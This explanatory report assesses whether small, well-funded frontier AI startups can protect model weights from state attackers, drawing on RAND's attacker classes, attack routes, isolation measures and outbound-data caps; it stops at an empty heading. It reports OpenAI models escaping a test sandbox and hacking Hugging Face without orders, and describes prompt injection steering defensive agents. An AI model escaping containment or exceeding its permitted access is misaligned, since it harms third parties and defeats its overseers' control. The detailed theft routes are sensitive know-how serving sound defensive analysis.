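# Can small frontier AI startups protect their model weights from state attackers?

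## Model weights, small frontier labs and the five security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A developer trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, by adjusting hundreds of billions of these numbers until the model predicts text well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without its developer. Foreign governments have good reason to want a copy of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day.

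Most companies that hold frontier model weights employ thousands of people. A few are small frontier startups, with tens to a few hundred staff and enough money to train models near the frontier. Whether such a startup can keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service depends on both the company and the attacker, and the term "state-level" covers a wide range of attackers.

A frontier model's weights are small enough to carry away. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation whose study of weight theft supplied much of the field's vocabulary, put their size in the terabytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a published model of the same name in July, with 975 billion parameters, or weights. These take up about 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each, a common precision, or about half a terabyte at half a byte each, a compression that reduces quality somewhat.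 Either version fits on a portable drive, and an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second would transfer the larger one in a little over four hours. RAND still considers the size an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice and block than the theft of a document.

Making the weights file is expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also had to gather data and work out methods. A thief avoids all of this but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which an engineer may be able to infer from the file.

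The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these, such as filters that screen requests, logs that staff review and accounts that the company can close, are separate from the weights, so a stolen copy comes without them. Others, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with weapons, are in the weights, but a modest amount of further training can remove them. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, made the same point about models that anyone may download. People can run them on their own or rented computers, which limits monitoring of misuse. The company also can't recall a stolen copy. By RAND's count, an irreversible leak of this kind had already happened to a leading model once, and possibly twice.

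### The startups in late 2026

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) fits the description best. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and it has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its staff at over 50 in August. A month earlier, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, counted 33 people on the company's LinkedIn page. The higher figure is more likely, because SSI avoids publicity and some employees probably aren't on LinkedIn.

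SSI has plenty of money. It had raised $7 billion before July 2026, according to the same Chinese report. That month the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest another $5 billion, according to several outlets, which would bring the total to about $12 billion if both figures are right. i-SCOOP, a business and technology site, reports that SSI is valued at $32 billion and has no revenue. SSI gets its computing from other companies. Google Cloud agreed in April 2025 to supply its TPU chips, and the Nvidia deal brings access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times its present computing power within twelve months.

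SSI had no customers when it made that deal. In late August, one of its investors announced that its first model was days away. A public launch would change the security problem considerably, because serving customers requires internet-facing servers, which a pure research lab can do without.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) presents its lack of products as a form of protection. Its website says that the way the business is set up keeps its work on safety and security, and its research progress, "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This is partly right. RAND names constant online availability as a main obstacle to isolating a model, and a lab with nothing to sell doesn't have to keep its model online or meet a launch date that might tempt it to skip a security control. But the statement mentions no security measures, and SSI has published no outside evaluation that would let anyone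 check the claim. SSI may also be less insulated than it says, since Globes reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The same website text also commits SSI to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible", which creates pressure to hurry even without customers.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 and was negotiating for another $5 to 6 billion in September 2026, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). By November, the planned round was $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, and a third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Customers use the company's Tinker platform to adapt models to their own needs.

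Thinking Machines also publishes Inkling's full weights, so there is no point in guarding them against theft. The same is true of every other company's published models. But anything Thinking Machines keeps private, such as a model still in training, is as worth stealing as SSI's models.

Newer companies also have a lot of money and few staff. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has started Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI. It raised $1.2 billion in its first round and has hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times story that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page relayed in December 2026. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) described another lab that raised $1 billion in nine months at a $6 billion valuation, also without a product.

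Discovery Loop has therefore raised about $28 million per employee, and SSI had raised about $140 million per employee even before Nvidia's investment. These companies can afford almost any security product on the market, but they lack people to run these products, and each person they assign to security is a noticeable share of their staff.

Small labs can also lose their ideas. Sutskever has argued that a shortage of ideas holds AI back more than a shortage of computing power, and SSI's investors are paying largely for ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's earlier study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that such know-how is harder to guard than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and conversations, and people who leave the lab can take it with them. A lab that secures its weights can therefore still lose the method that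 produced them. The researchers still put protecting the weights first and add the measures for insights on top.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class specifies the people, time, money and prior access available for a single operation. Each also has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

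| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
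| OC4, ordinary operations of leading cyber powers | 100, from hackers to spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the strongest cyber powers | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

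Each class includes the abilities of those below it, so a state operation can also use an insider. The steps between classes are uneven, and from OC4 to OC5 the team grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold.

An ordinary state operation has about twice as many people as SSI has employees, and all of them work on the theft. But its budget of $10 million is only about 0.14% of the $7 billion that SSI had raised by July. Comparing budgets somewhat overstates SSI's advantage. As RAND notes, a state has usually paid for its tools and access long before it picks a target, so the marginal cost of one more operation is low.

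The head counts may also be going out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in 2026, but AI systems can now do some of a hacking team's work. According to i-SCOOP, OpenAI disclosed this year that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A group of far fewer than 100 people might now manage an OC4 operation.

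"State-level" thus covers two quite different kinds of operation, and whether a small startup can protect its weights from a state depends on which kind it faces. OC4 operations are routine. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of them a year, and many other intelligence agencies can run them too. OC5 operations are the handful that the most capable states care about most. A lab at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations, but it has no comparable assurance against OC5.

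Which security level matters for a given lab depends on how badly a government wants its model weights, and that can change faster than a building or a network can. A startup with an unproven idea may attract only routine attention. If rivals come to believe a year later that its model is ahead of theirs, it may become a top priority while still relying on defences it began building when there was little interest in it.

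The levels are cumulative, and RAND lists benchmark measures for each. At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops, but has no real defence against its own staff. SL3 adds that defence by letting authorised employees reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and by requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions. SL4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. SL5 moves the weights to a completely isolated network.

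RAND meant these lists as guidance for security teams and said it did not intend them as a complete standard. The SL5 Standard, a 2026 draft by the SL5 Task Force, sets out controls for the top level that supplement a US government catalogue of security controls. Its first revision focuses on work that takes years, such as building facilities and buying hardware, so that AI companies could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

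### What "secure" can mean

The words "likely", "most" and "plausibly" don't specify probabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a definition with numbers. It counts a company as secure if China would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal its weights over two years while treating the theft as one of its three highest-priority cyber operations of the year. Greenblatt thinks this roughly corresponds to SL5.

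The definition is useful because it specifies an effort, a period and a probability, and a security claim that omits any of these is hard to assess. It is also less demanding than it may sound. A 10 to 20% risk of theft over two years, spread evenly, is a 5 to 11% risk each year. At that annual rate, the risk over five years would be 23 to 43%.

The number of attempts matters as much as time. RAND's experts judged the feasibility of each attack for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a lab stops all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A lab that stops 95% of ordinary state operations would have only a 36% chance of stopping twenty in a row. To have a 90% chance of stopping ten in a row, it would need to stop about 99% of operations. Real attempts are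 not independent, since attackers learn from failure and a lab that catches an intruder can fix the vulnerability. Still, saying that a lab "can likely thwart" an operation is a much weaker claim than saying that it will probably still have sole possession of its weights in two years. Outsiders also do not know how many operations a small lab should expect.

A former security professional objected to Greenblatt's definition, arguing that nothing is fully state-proof and that no set of measures would give 80% protection for two years to a file in regular use. The critic said the only sure method would be never to create the file. The critic added that RAND had left out some standard espionage techniques, and that companies would refuse the isolation and supplier controls that RAND does list. In the critic's experience, clients who hear what their chosen level of assurance requires tend to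 install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

The public record gives the critic some support on the first point. RAND lists severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, in Iran's nuclear programme, and at Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. But the list covers only successful attacks, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate, or to confirm or rule out the 80% figure. Better data are unlikely to appear soon. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about OC4 and OC5, and many of those with a national security background told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a lab has detected no theft, that is only weak evidence that none took place.

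The critic's other prediction, that companies will settle for substitutes, is easier to test. It can be tested by checking which controls a company has installed and what it uses in place of the rest, without any knowledge of secret operations.

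## How a state would go about stealing the weights

To steal a lab's weights, an attacker has to get into its systems, reach the file and move it out, a step called exfiltration. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods that can help an attacker do this, from a fraudulent email to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

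RAND asked its experts to rate how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed by each route. On their five-point scale, 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 4 means 60 to 80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table groups the routes into seven families by what the attacker needs, and its last three columns show how many routes in each family scored 4 or 5.

| Family | Routes | What the attacker needs | OC3, criminals and insiders | OC4, ordinary state operations | OC5, top-priority state operations |
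|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws and unguarded openings | 11 | A flaw, a configuration mistake or a forgotten copy of the weights | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Stolen credentials | 5 | Someone else's password, key or login | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| People and pressure | 5 | An employee, job applicant, investor or executive who helps, knowingly or not | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 5 | Control over a product, a piece of code or a firm that the lab relies on | 3 | 3 | 4 |
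| Physical access | 7 | Someone close enough to handle a device, or armed force | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Interception and leaking signals | 3 | A tapped line, equipment near the machines or a way across an air gap | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Querying the model | 2 | A very large number of the model's answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | | 13 | 18 | 29 |

No route scored 4 or 5 for amateurs (OC1), and only two did for lone professionals (OC2): attacking software the victim hasn't updated, and tricking employees.

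RAND counted a route as successful if it directly advanced the theft, even if other steps remained, and it assumed a victim with only the basic protections of SL1, so these scores are not the chances of stealing the weights. A theft that needs three successive steps, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about 51% of the time. But a state rarely depends on one route per step. If it has two independent 80% routes for each step, its chance of success rises to about 88%. A lab therefore can't make up for a gap in one family by spending more on another.

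A top-priority operation (OC5) adds eleven routes to those open to an ordinary one (OC4). Six of the eleven involve people or physical access, so the two levels differ more in their use of agents, investors and burglars than in their hacking. The scores for these human and physical routes are also the least certain, because RAND's experts largely agreed about digital attacks but gave widely varying answers about people, buildings and suppliers.

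### What the routes require

The most expensive software tool is the zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND found market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so an ordinary state operation could buy four of the most expensive ones with its whole budget. States also find their own zero-days and can keep them for a long time. An earlier RAND study found that it took a median of five years for an outsider to discover the same flaw.

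Several layers of defence may hold against an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can defeat both the layers and the monitoring software. RAND's experts gave criminals a 20 to 40% chance of success with zero-days on that scale, and ordinary state operations 60 to 80%. China has a particular advantage in acquiring zero-days. Its law requires people who find new flaws to report them to the state, and it has steered East Asia's zero-day market towards its military and intelligence services since 2016, according to DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn*.

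Other attacks of this kind need no rare tools. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished weights, and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. An ordinary state operation has a more than 80% chance of exploiting a poorly guarded copy. This is one of the cheaper gaps for a small lab to close, because the main task is keeping track of every copy.

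Stolen credentials let an attacker log in as a legitimate user. Even an amateur has a 40 to 60% chance of tricking an employee or finding an exposed password at a company with SL1 protections. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung this way. Experts told RAND that some staff hold emergency rights, such as access to every encryption key, that bypass the normal defences. At a startup, these people are probably also busy engineers or researchers, because the company has few other staff.

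Criminals can bribe or threaten an insider, someone with legitimate access, about as well as an ordinary state operation can. States are much better than criminals at training an agent to apply for a job, or at gaining influence over a company through an investment. Both methods score 1 for criminals, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. A recruiter can also hide who is paying and adapt the story to the target's beliefs. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast might copy a file to try to slow it down, which is a concern for a lab that hires people for their commitment to safety.

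Attackers can go through suppliers because every lab runs code and equipment that it did not make. They may also find it easier to physically reach a laptop in a hotel room or a phone at an airport than to enter the lab's building, and ordinary state operations have a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding this way. Military takeover scores only 2 even at OC5, partly because the scores reflect whether an attacker would be willing to accept the consequences.

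Computers also leak information through their power use, radio emissions and sound. Many experts think these signals are too slow to carry a whole set of weights, but an attacker may need only the key that decrypts the weights. A 256-bit key is about 60 billion times smaller than a 1.95-terabyte model. Ordinary state operations have a 20 to 40% chance of crossing an air gap (the absence of any network connection to the outside), compared with 60 to 80% for top-priority operations.

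Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for criminals and insiders but higher for at least one class of state operation. RAND counts eight, apparently leaving out military takeover. These routes include exploiting leaked signals, planting job candidates, hiding weaknesses in security products, and getting past a building's locks and cameras. A lab that prepares only for criminals has little reason to consider any of them.

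### Theft compared with the alternatives

A state has reason to steal weights only if it can't get something nearly as good more cheaply. Suppose the weights are worth *V* to the state and its best alternative is worth *A* after costs. If an attempt costs *C*, including the harm from exposure, and succeeds with probability *p*, theft pays when *p*(*V* − *A*) > *C*. If the attempt costs OC4's full budget of $10 million and has an even chance of success, the weights have to be worth only $20 million more than the alternative. If it costs OC5's full $1 billion and has an 80% chance, the difference has to exceed $1.25 billion.

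Almost any model near the frontier would meet the OC4 condition. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, stealing one could give a rival country years of technological advantage. Yet as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This could be because thefts went undetected, or because states have good alternatives to stealing weights, one of which has been heavily used.

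That alternative is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the fullest official account of Chinese distillation campaigns in a joint advisory. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The companies sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide the customer's identity. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

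The agencies say distillation shortened these companies' development times, reduced their costs and formed the core of their strategy. They infer the last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Campaigns on that scale do show that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but not how good their models would have been without it. Some details are also imprecise. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3, but it came out months after the original versions of both.

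Still, the advisory suggests that RAND's 2024 scores for distillation understate its usefulness. The experts gave ordinary state operations only a 20 to 40% chance of replicating a model this way, but a buyer who wants a strong competing model doesn't need a faithful replica. RAND also noted that the odds could change quickly.

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information with one another. A lab doesn't need these measures until it launches a public product, because distillation requires the model's answers and outsiders can't get any while only the lab's own staff can use it. The same applies to model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights themselves from many answers.

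But staying private also makes theft more attractive, because a state can't settle for imitating an unreleased model's abilities as it could with a public model. In the inequality above, *A* falls while *V* stays the same. A lab like SSI therefore offers fewer ways in, but a determined state will put more of its effort into those that remain.

Open-weight models are another substitute for stolen weights, and they are free. The Decoder reported that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on a simulated network attack. A state that can wait that long may have little reason to steal a model that open ones will soon match. The institute cautions that the recent gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability. Waiting also won't help if a small lab has found a method that nobody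 else has.

For that kind of lab, the closest substitute for theft is to hire its researchers or get them to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between weights, which a thief can use at once, and know-how, which can improve every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good idea can replace a lot of hardware. But it helps only a state that has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Hiring is also slow, and researchers may turn down a foreign government's offer. A state would do best to take both the weights and the know-how, and a lab of fifty people has few ways to hide either.

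### When a small lab becomes a top priority

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is designed mainly for labs that are close to fully automating AI research. By then, much of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the lab rather than from serving customers. Other states would have strong reasons to acquire such a model or to prevent a rival from having it. A lab with no customers could reach this point as easily as one with millions, so its lack of revenue does not make it a minor target. SSI has published nothing that would let an outsider judge how close it is to automating its research.

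Being little known gives a startup some protection against criminals who pick well-known victims, but much less against a state, and the best-funded startups aren't obscure anyway. SSI has a famous founder, and its investors and computing suppliers know at least something about its plans. An intelligence service can also infer from an order for ten times as much computing power that a lab may be about to train something important.

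A state that remains unsure can run an ordinary operation to find out. The leading powers can run far more of these each year than there are companies training models near the frontier. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. An intruder who comes only to look around may also stay, since most state-backed hacking groups go undiscovered for years. By the time a lab becomes a top priority, its attacker could already have been inside for some time. A lab should therefore choose its security level for the model it expects to have in two or three years rather than the one it has now.

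### How AI has cut the cost of attack

RAND's scores date from 2024, when skilled people still did nearly all the work of a serious intrusion. AISI measures how far models can replace those people by estimating how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete alone. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Doubling every 4.7 months means a nearly sixfold increase in a year, and later models exceeded that trend.

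AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first access to full control. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A long attempt cost about $85 with Opus, according to The Decoder, and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

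The Decoder reported that two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the simulation, and that GLM-5.2, an open model, does about as well as Opus 4.5 for roughly $46 an attempt. At Opus's price of $85 an attempt, RAND's amateur could make 11 attempts with a $1,000 budget, and an ordinary state operation could make more than 117,000 with $10 million. Most of these attempts would fail, though, because Opus gets only halfway on average.

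The test conditions favour the attacker. AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalised for setting off alerts. A small lab can take the least comfort from the lack of defenders, because a company without a night shift has no active defenders for much of the week either.

Real products are harder to break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models look for zero-days in actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the elite category. Low costs in a simulation therefore mean that far more attackers can now afford the routine parts of an intrusion, but not that $85 buys the weights of a well-defended lab. The harder parts may become affordable too. After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not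 rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, when they escaped from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained the attack, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI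 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The breach matters to small labs because it shows that models can get into a working company's systems, not only simulated networks, and because the attack started inside a frontier lab. A startup that trains capable models will have to test them too, and a model that can break out of its test environment might also reach the weights or open a path for someone else. The current SL5 Standard includes no measures specific to misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), although many defences against states should also work against such models.

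OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its safeguards for public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Its plan for research systems now includes tighter network access, more monitoring and regular automated security tests. OpenAI expects the stricter test environment to slow its research while it fixes the flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A similar delay would hurt a startup trying to catch up at least as much.

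### What the same models give a small security team

Hugging Face also used AI agents in its response. They analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, find the affected credentials and separate real activity from decoys. A small team would probably have needed far longer to read that many records by hand. The company then closed both flaws that had let the attackers run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and changed its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

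Hugging Face began its investigation with Anthropic's Opus, Fortune reported, but the safety filters of commercial services blocked the malicious code that investigators needed to examine. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. It has since joined an OpenAI programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Other small companies should arrange such access before an attack. A frontier startup may do even better by running its own model without filters, if that model is good at security work.

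A lab could also have a model attack its own network to test its defenses. At $85 a run, daily tests would cost about $31,000 a year, well below the cost of one experienced security engineer. The lab would still need an engineer to judge the findings and make the repairs, but a team of three or four people could test far more often than they could by hand, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the network.

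Keeping its network small may be the best security decision a startup can make. People often argue that AI favours attackers, because an attacker needs only one opening while defenders have to protect everything. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, bases this argument on cost. If the best models become expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across all their systems, while attackers can concentrate on one part. This is a serious problem for a hospital or bank with thousands of old machines, but a smaller one for a startup with billions of dollars, a few dozen laptops and a network it can still redesign.

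Finding flaws faster helps only if someone can fix them. A lab can correct its own code in hours, but it has to wait for the supplier to fix an operating system, a network switch or a graphics chip. In the meantime it can disconnect the faulty part, which is easier for a research lab than for a company with customers online. AI also helps less against human and physical attacks, which account for most of the difference between an ordinary state operation and a top-priority one. A model can flag unusual logins and downloads, but it can't stop someone from blackmailing an employee.

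Defensive agents need to read logs, code and configuration files across the company to be useful, so an attacker who takes control of one gains the same access. RAND's experts gave ordinary state operations a 60 to 80% chance of making progress by feeding a model instructions that cause it to run harmful code. A lab can let its agents search for flaws almost everywhere, but it should give none of them permission to read or copy the weights.

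## Isolating the weights inside the computer cluster

The chips that train and run a model read its weights constantly, so a lab can't stop all reading of them. But it can control which machines hold the weights, which programs run on those machines and how much data leaves them. The aim is to make one small part of the cluster (the connected machines on which the lab trains its models) the only place where anyone could steal the weights, and to slow any theft from there.

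RAND's benchmarks demand more isolation at each level:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from the outside world, with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that can't output the weights |
| How staff reach them | Through vetted software, a server with limited output or an isolated network | As at SL3, with simple special-purpose hardware on every outside connection | In person and never alone; outside connections only for critical production uses |
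| How much data may leave | From the limited server, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size a year | About 5% of the weights' size a year over all connections, enforced by hardware | From the isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month in all forms |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others fail. The tamperproof devices at SL5 would let a lab run and adjust a model without being able to copy it, but as of 2024 RAND knew of no working example.

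### Fewer copies and narrower access

The first step is to reduce the number of copies, because the other measures protect only the copies the lab knows about. At SL3, a lab may keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but researchers can't make more. Copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

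Training makes it difficult to isolate the weights, because a lab needs checkpoints to resume a long run after a failure. A run that saved a checkpoint every hour for ninety days and deleted nothing would leave 2,160. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems. Automatically deleting old checkpoints would also help.

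RAND expects strong encryption of the stored weights from SL2 onwards, with the keys in a separate management system, so that someone who steals a disk gets nothing usable. Encrypted storage does not stop an attacker who controls the machine while the model is running, because the chips compute on decrypted weights. Confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner during processing, is meant to protect the weights from such an attacker.

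Most staff don't need to see the weights. For ordinary use, a program can accept text and return text. For further training, RAND suggests one function that runs inputs through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another that passes error signals back through it. Neither function returns the weights, but the security team has to look for indirect ways to extract them. A function that returns a single chosen weight could expose the whole model if someone called it a trillion times. A researcher who can choose any formula for scoring the model's errors can write one whose scores reveal the weights.

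RAND allows two arrangements for research that needs more freedom than this. Researchers can run any code on a server that releases very little data, or work freely on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

In RAND's example, each approved researcher can take 1 gigabyte a month off the limited server, with up to 50 accounts allowed. If all of them used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave each year. That is 30% of a two-terabyte model, far above the 1% RAND gives as an example. Even ten accounts would release 6%. A small lab would do better to set one limit for the whole team and divide it among the researchers.

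A narrow interface protects the weights only if the software behind it is secure. Labs can therefore require signed code. Reviewers attach a cryptographic signature to each program they approve, and the machine runs only signed programs that haven't been changed since. A signature proves who approved the code but doesn't prove that the code is harmless, so RAND also requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At SL4, changes to the interface must also wait about 24 hours, which prevents an intruder with several stolen accounts from proposing and approving a change overnight.

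An attacker may still be able to combine permitted operations into a forbidden one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that current confidential-computing systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

### Two boundaries around the weights

The Standard puts the lab's whole development operation on an air-gapped network, which may connect several data centres and offices through encrypted lines. The network contains weight enclaves, the only places where programs can read the protected models' weights. In these enclaves, the lab trains, fine-tunes and runs the models and researches their internal workings.

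Researchers do the rest of their work on the wider air-gapped network. They can write and test code there without full human review, and AI agents can run experiments on machines with limited privileges. A thief trying to steal the weights over the network therefore has to get them out of the enclave and then across the air gap.

Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave, even if the lab's monitoring fails to detect a theft. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. To move more data than the limit allows, such as a full set of weights, a lab has to carry it on encrypted drives. This is safer than a fast connection, which an attacker could exploit at any time, because transfers by drive are rare and guards can supervise them.

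The lab also has to bring in training text, software and other outside material, which it holds in a separate staging area and screens for hidden attacks. The Standard says the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An air gap therefore doesn't guarantee that there is no malicious code inside, though it makes it harder to send that code instructions or get results out. RAND recommends testing the isolation continually by planting a program inside that tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

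### How long a capped connection takes to leak the weights

A cap on outbound data limits how much an attacker can steal over the network, whatever method they use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. The cap doesn't depend on recognising stolen data, which an attacker can encrypt or disguise. This is useful in a training cluster because the usual monitoring techniques may be unable to keep up with the traffic there, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

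The time that a theft takes follows from the size of the model and the cap:

days to leak = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (8 × bytes allowed out per day)

A model with two trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day on outbound data, the weights would take 2,000 days to leak, or about five and a half years. A thief who first compressed them to 4 bits each would finish in 1,000 days.

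RAND suggests a larger margin, treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because compression may improve and part of a model may be useful without the rest. The table applies this margin to the same model under several limits.

| Data leaving | Days for the full 2 terabytes | Days at 4 bits (1 terabyte) | Days with RAND's margin (0.2 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the full file a year (SL4) | 7,300 | 3,650 | 730 |
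| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | about 1,220 | about 610 | about 120 |
| 4 terabytes a day (a large public service) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

SL5 looks weaker than SL4 here only because its limit is fixed, while SL4's grows with the model. An SL5 lab must also meet the SL4 limit on its continuous connections, and several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. For SL4, RAND's margin implies a cap of 5% of the smaller figure, or 10 gigabytes a year (about 27 megabytes a day).

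The extra time helps mainly by giving the lab more chances to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this by combining the duration of a theft with a fixed daily probability of detection. If that probability is 0.5%, a thief who needs 1,000 days has less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 200 days has a 37% chance. A lab that ignores compression when setting its cap could therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

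RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Ryan Greenblatt, who made an early detailed case for caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, gave a 25% chance that a cap could fairly cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that caps would at least be a useful line of defence. These were one researcher's guesses about companies that serve customers, and a lab without customers should have better odds.

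A cap on outbound data may keep an intruder from removing the model, but the intruder may still be able to use it inside the lab. Algorithmic insights are also far too small for a cap to stop. At 1 gigabyte a day, 10 megabytes of research notes could leave in under fifteen minutes.

### The advantage of having no customers

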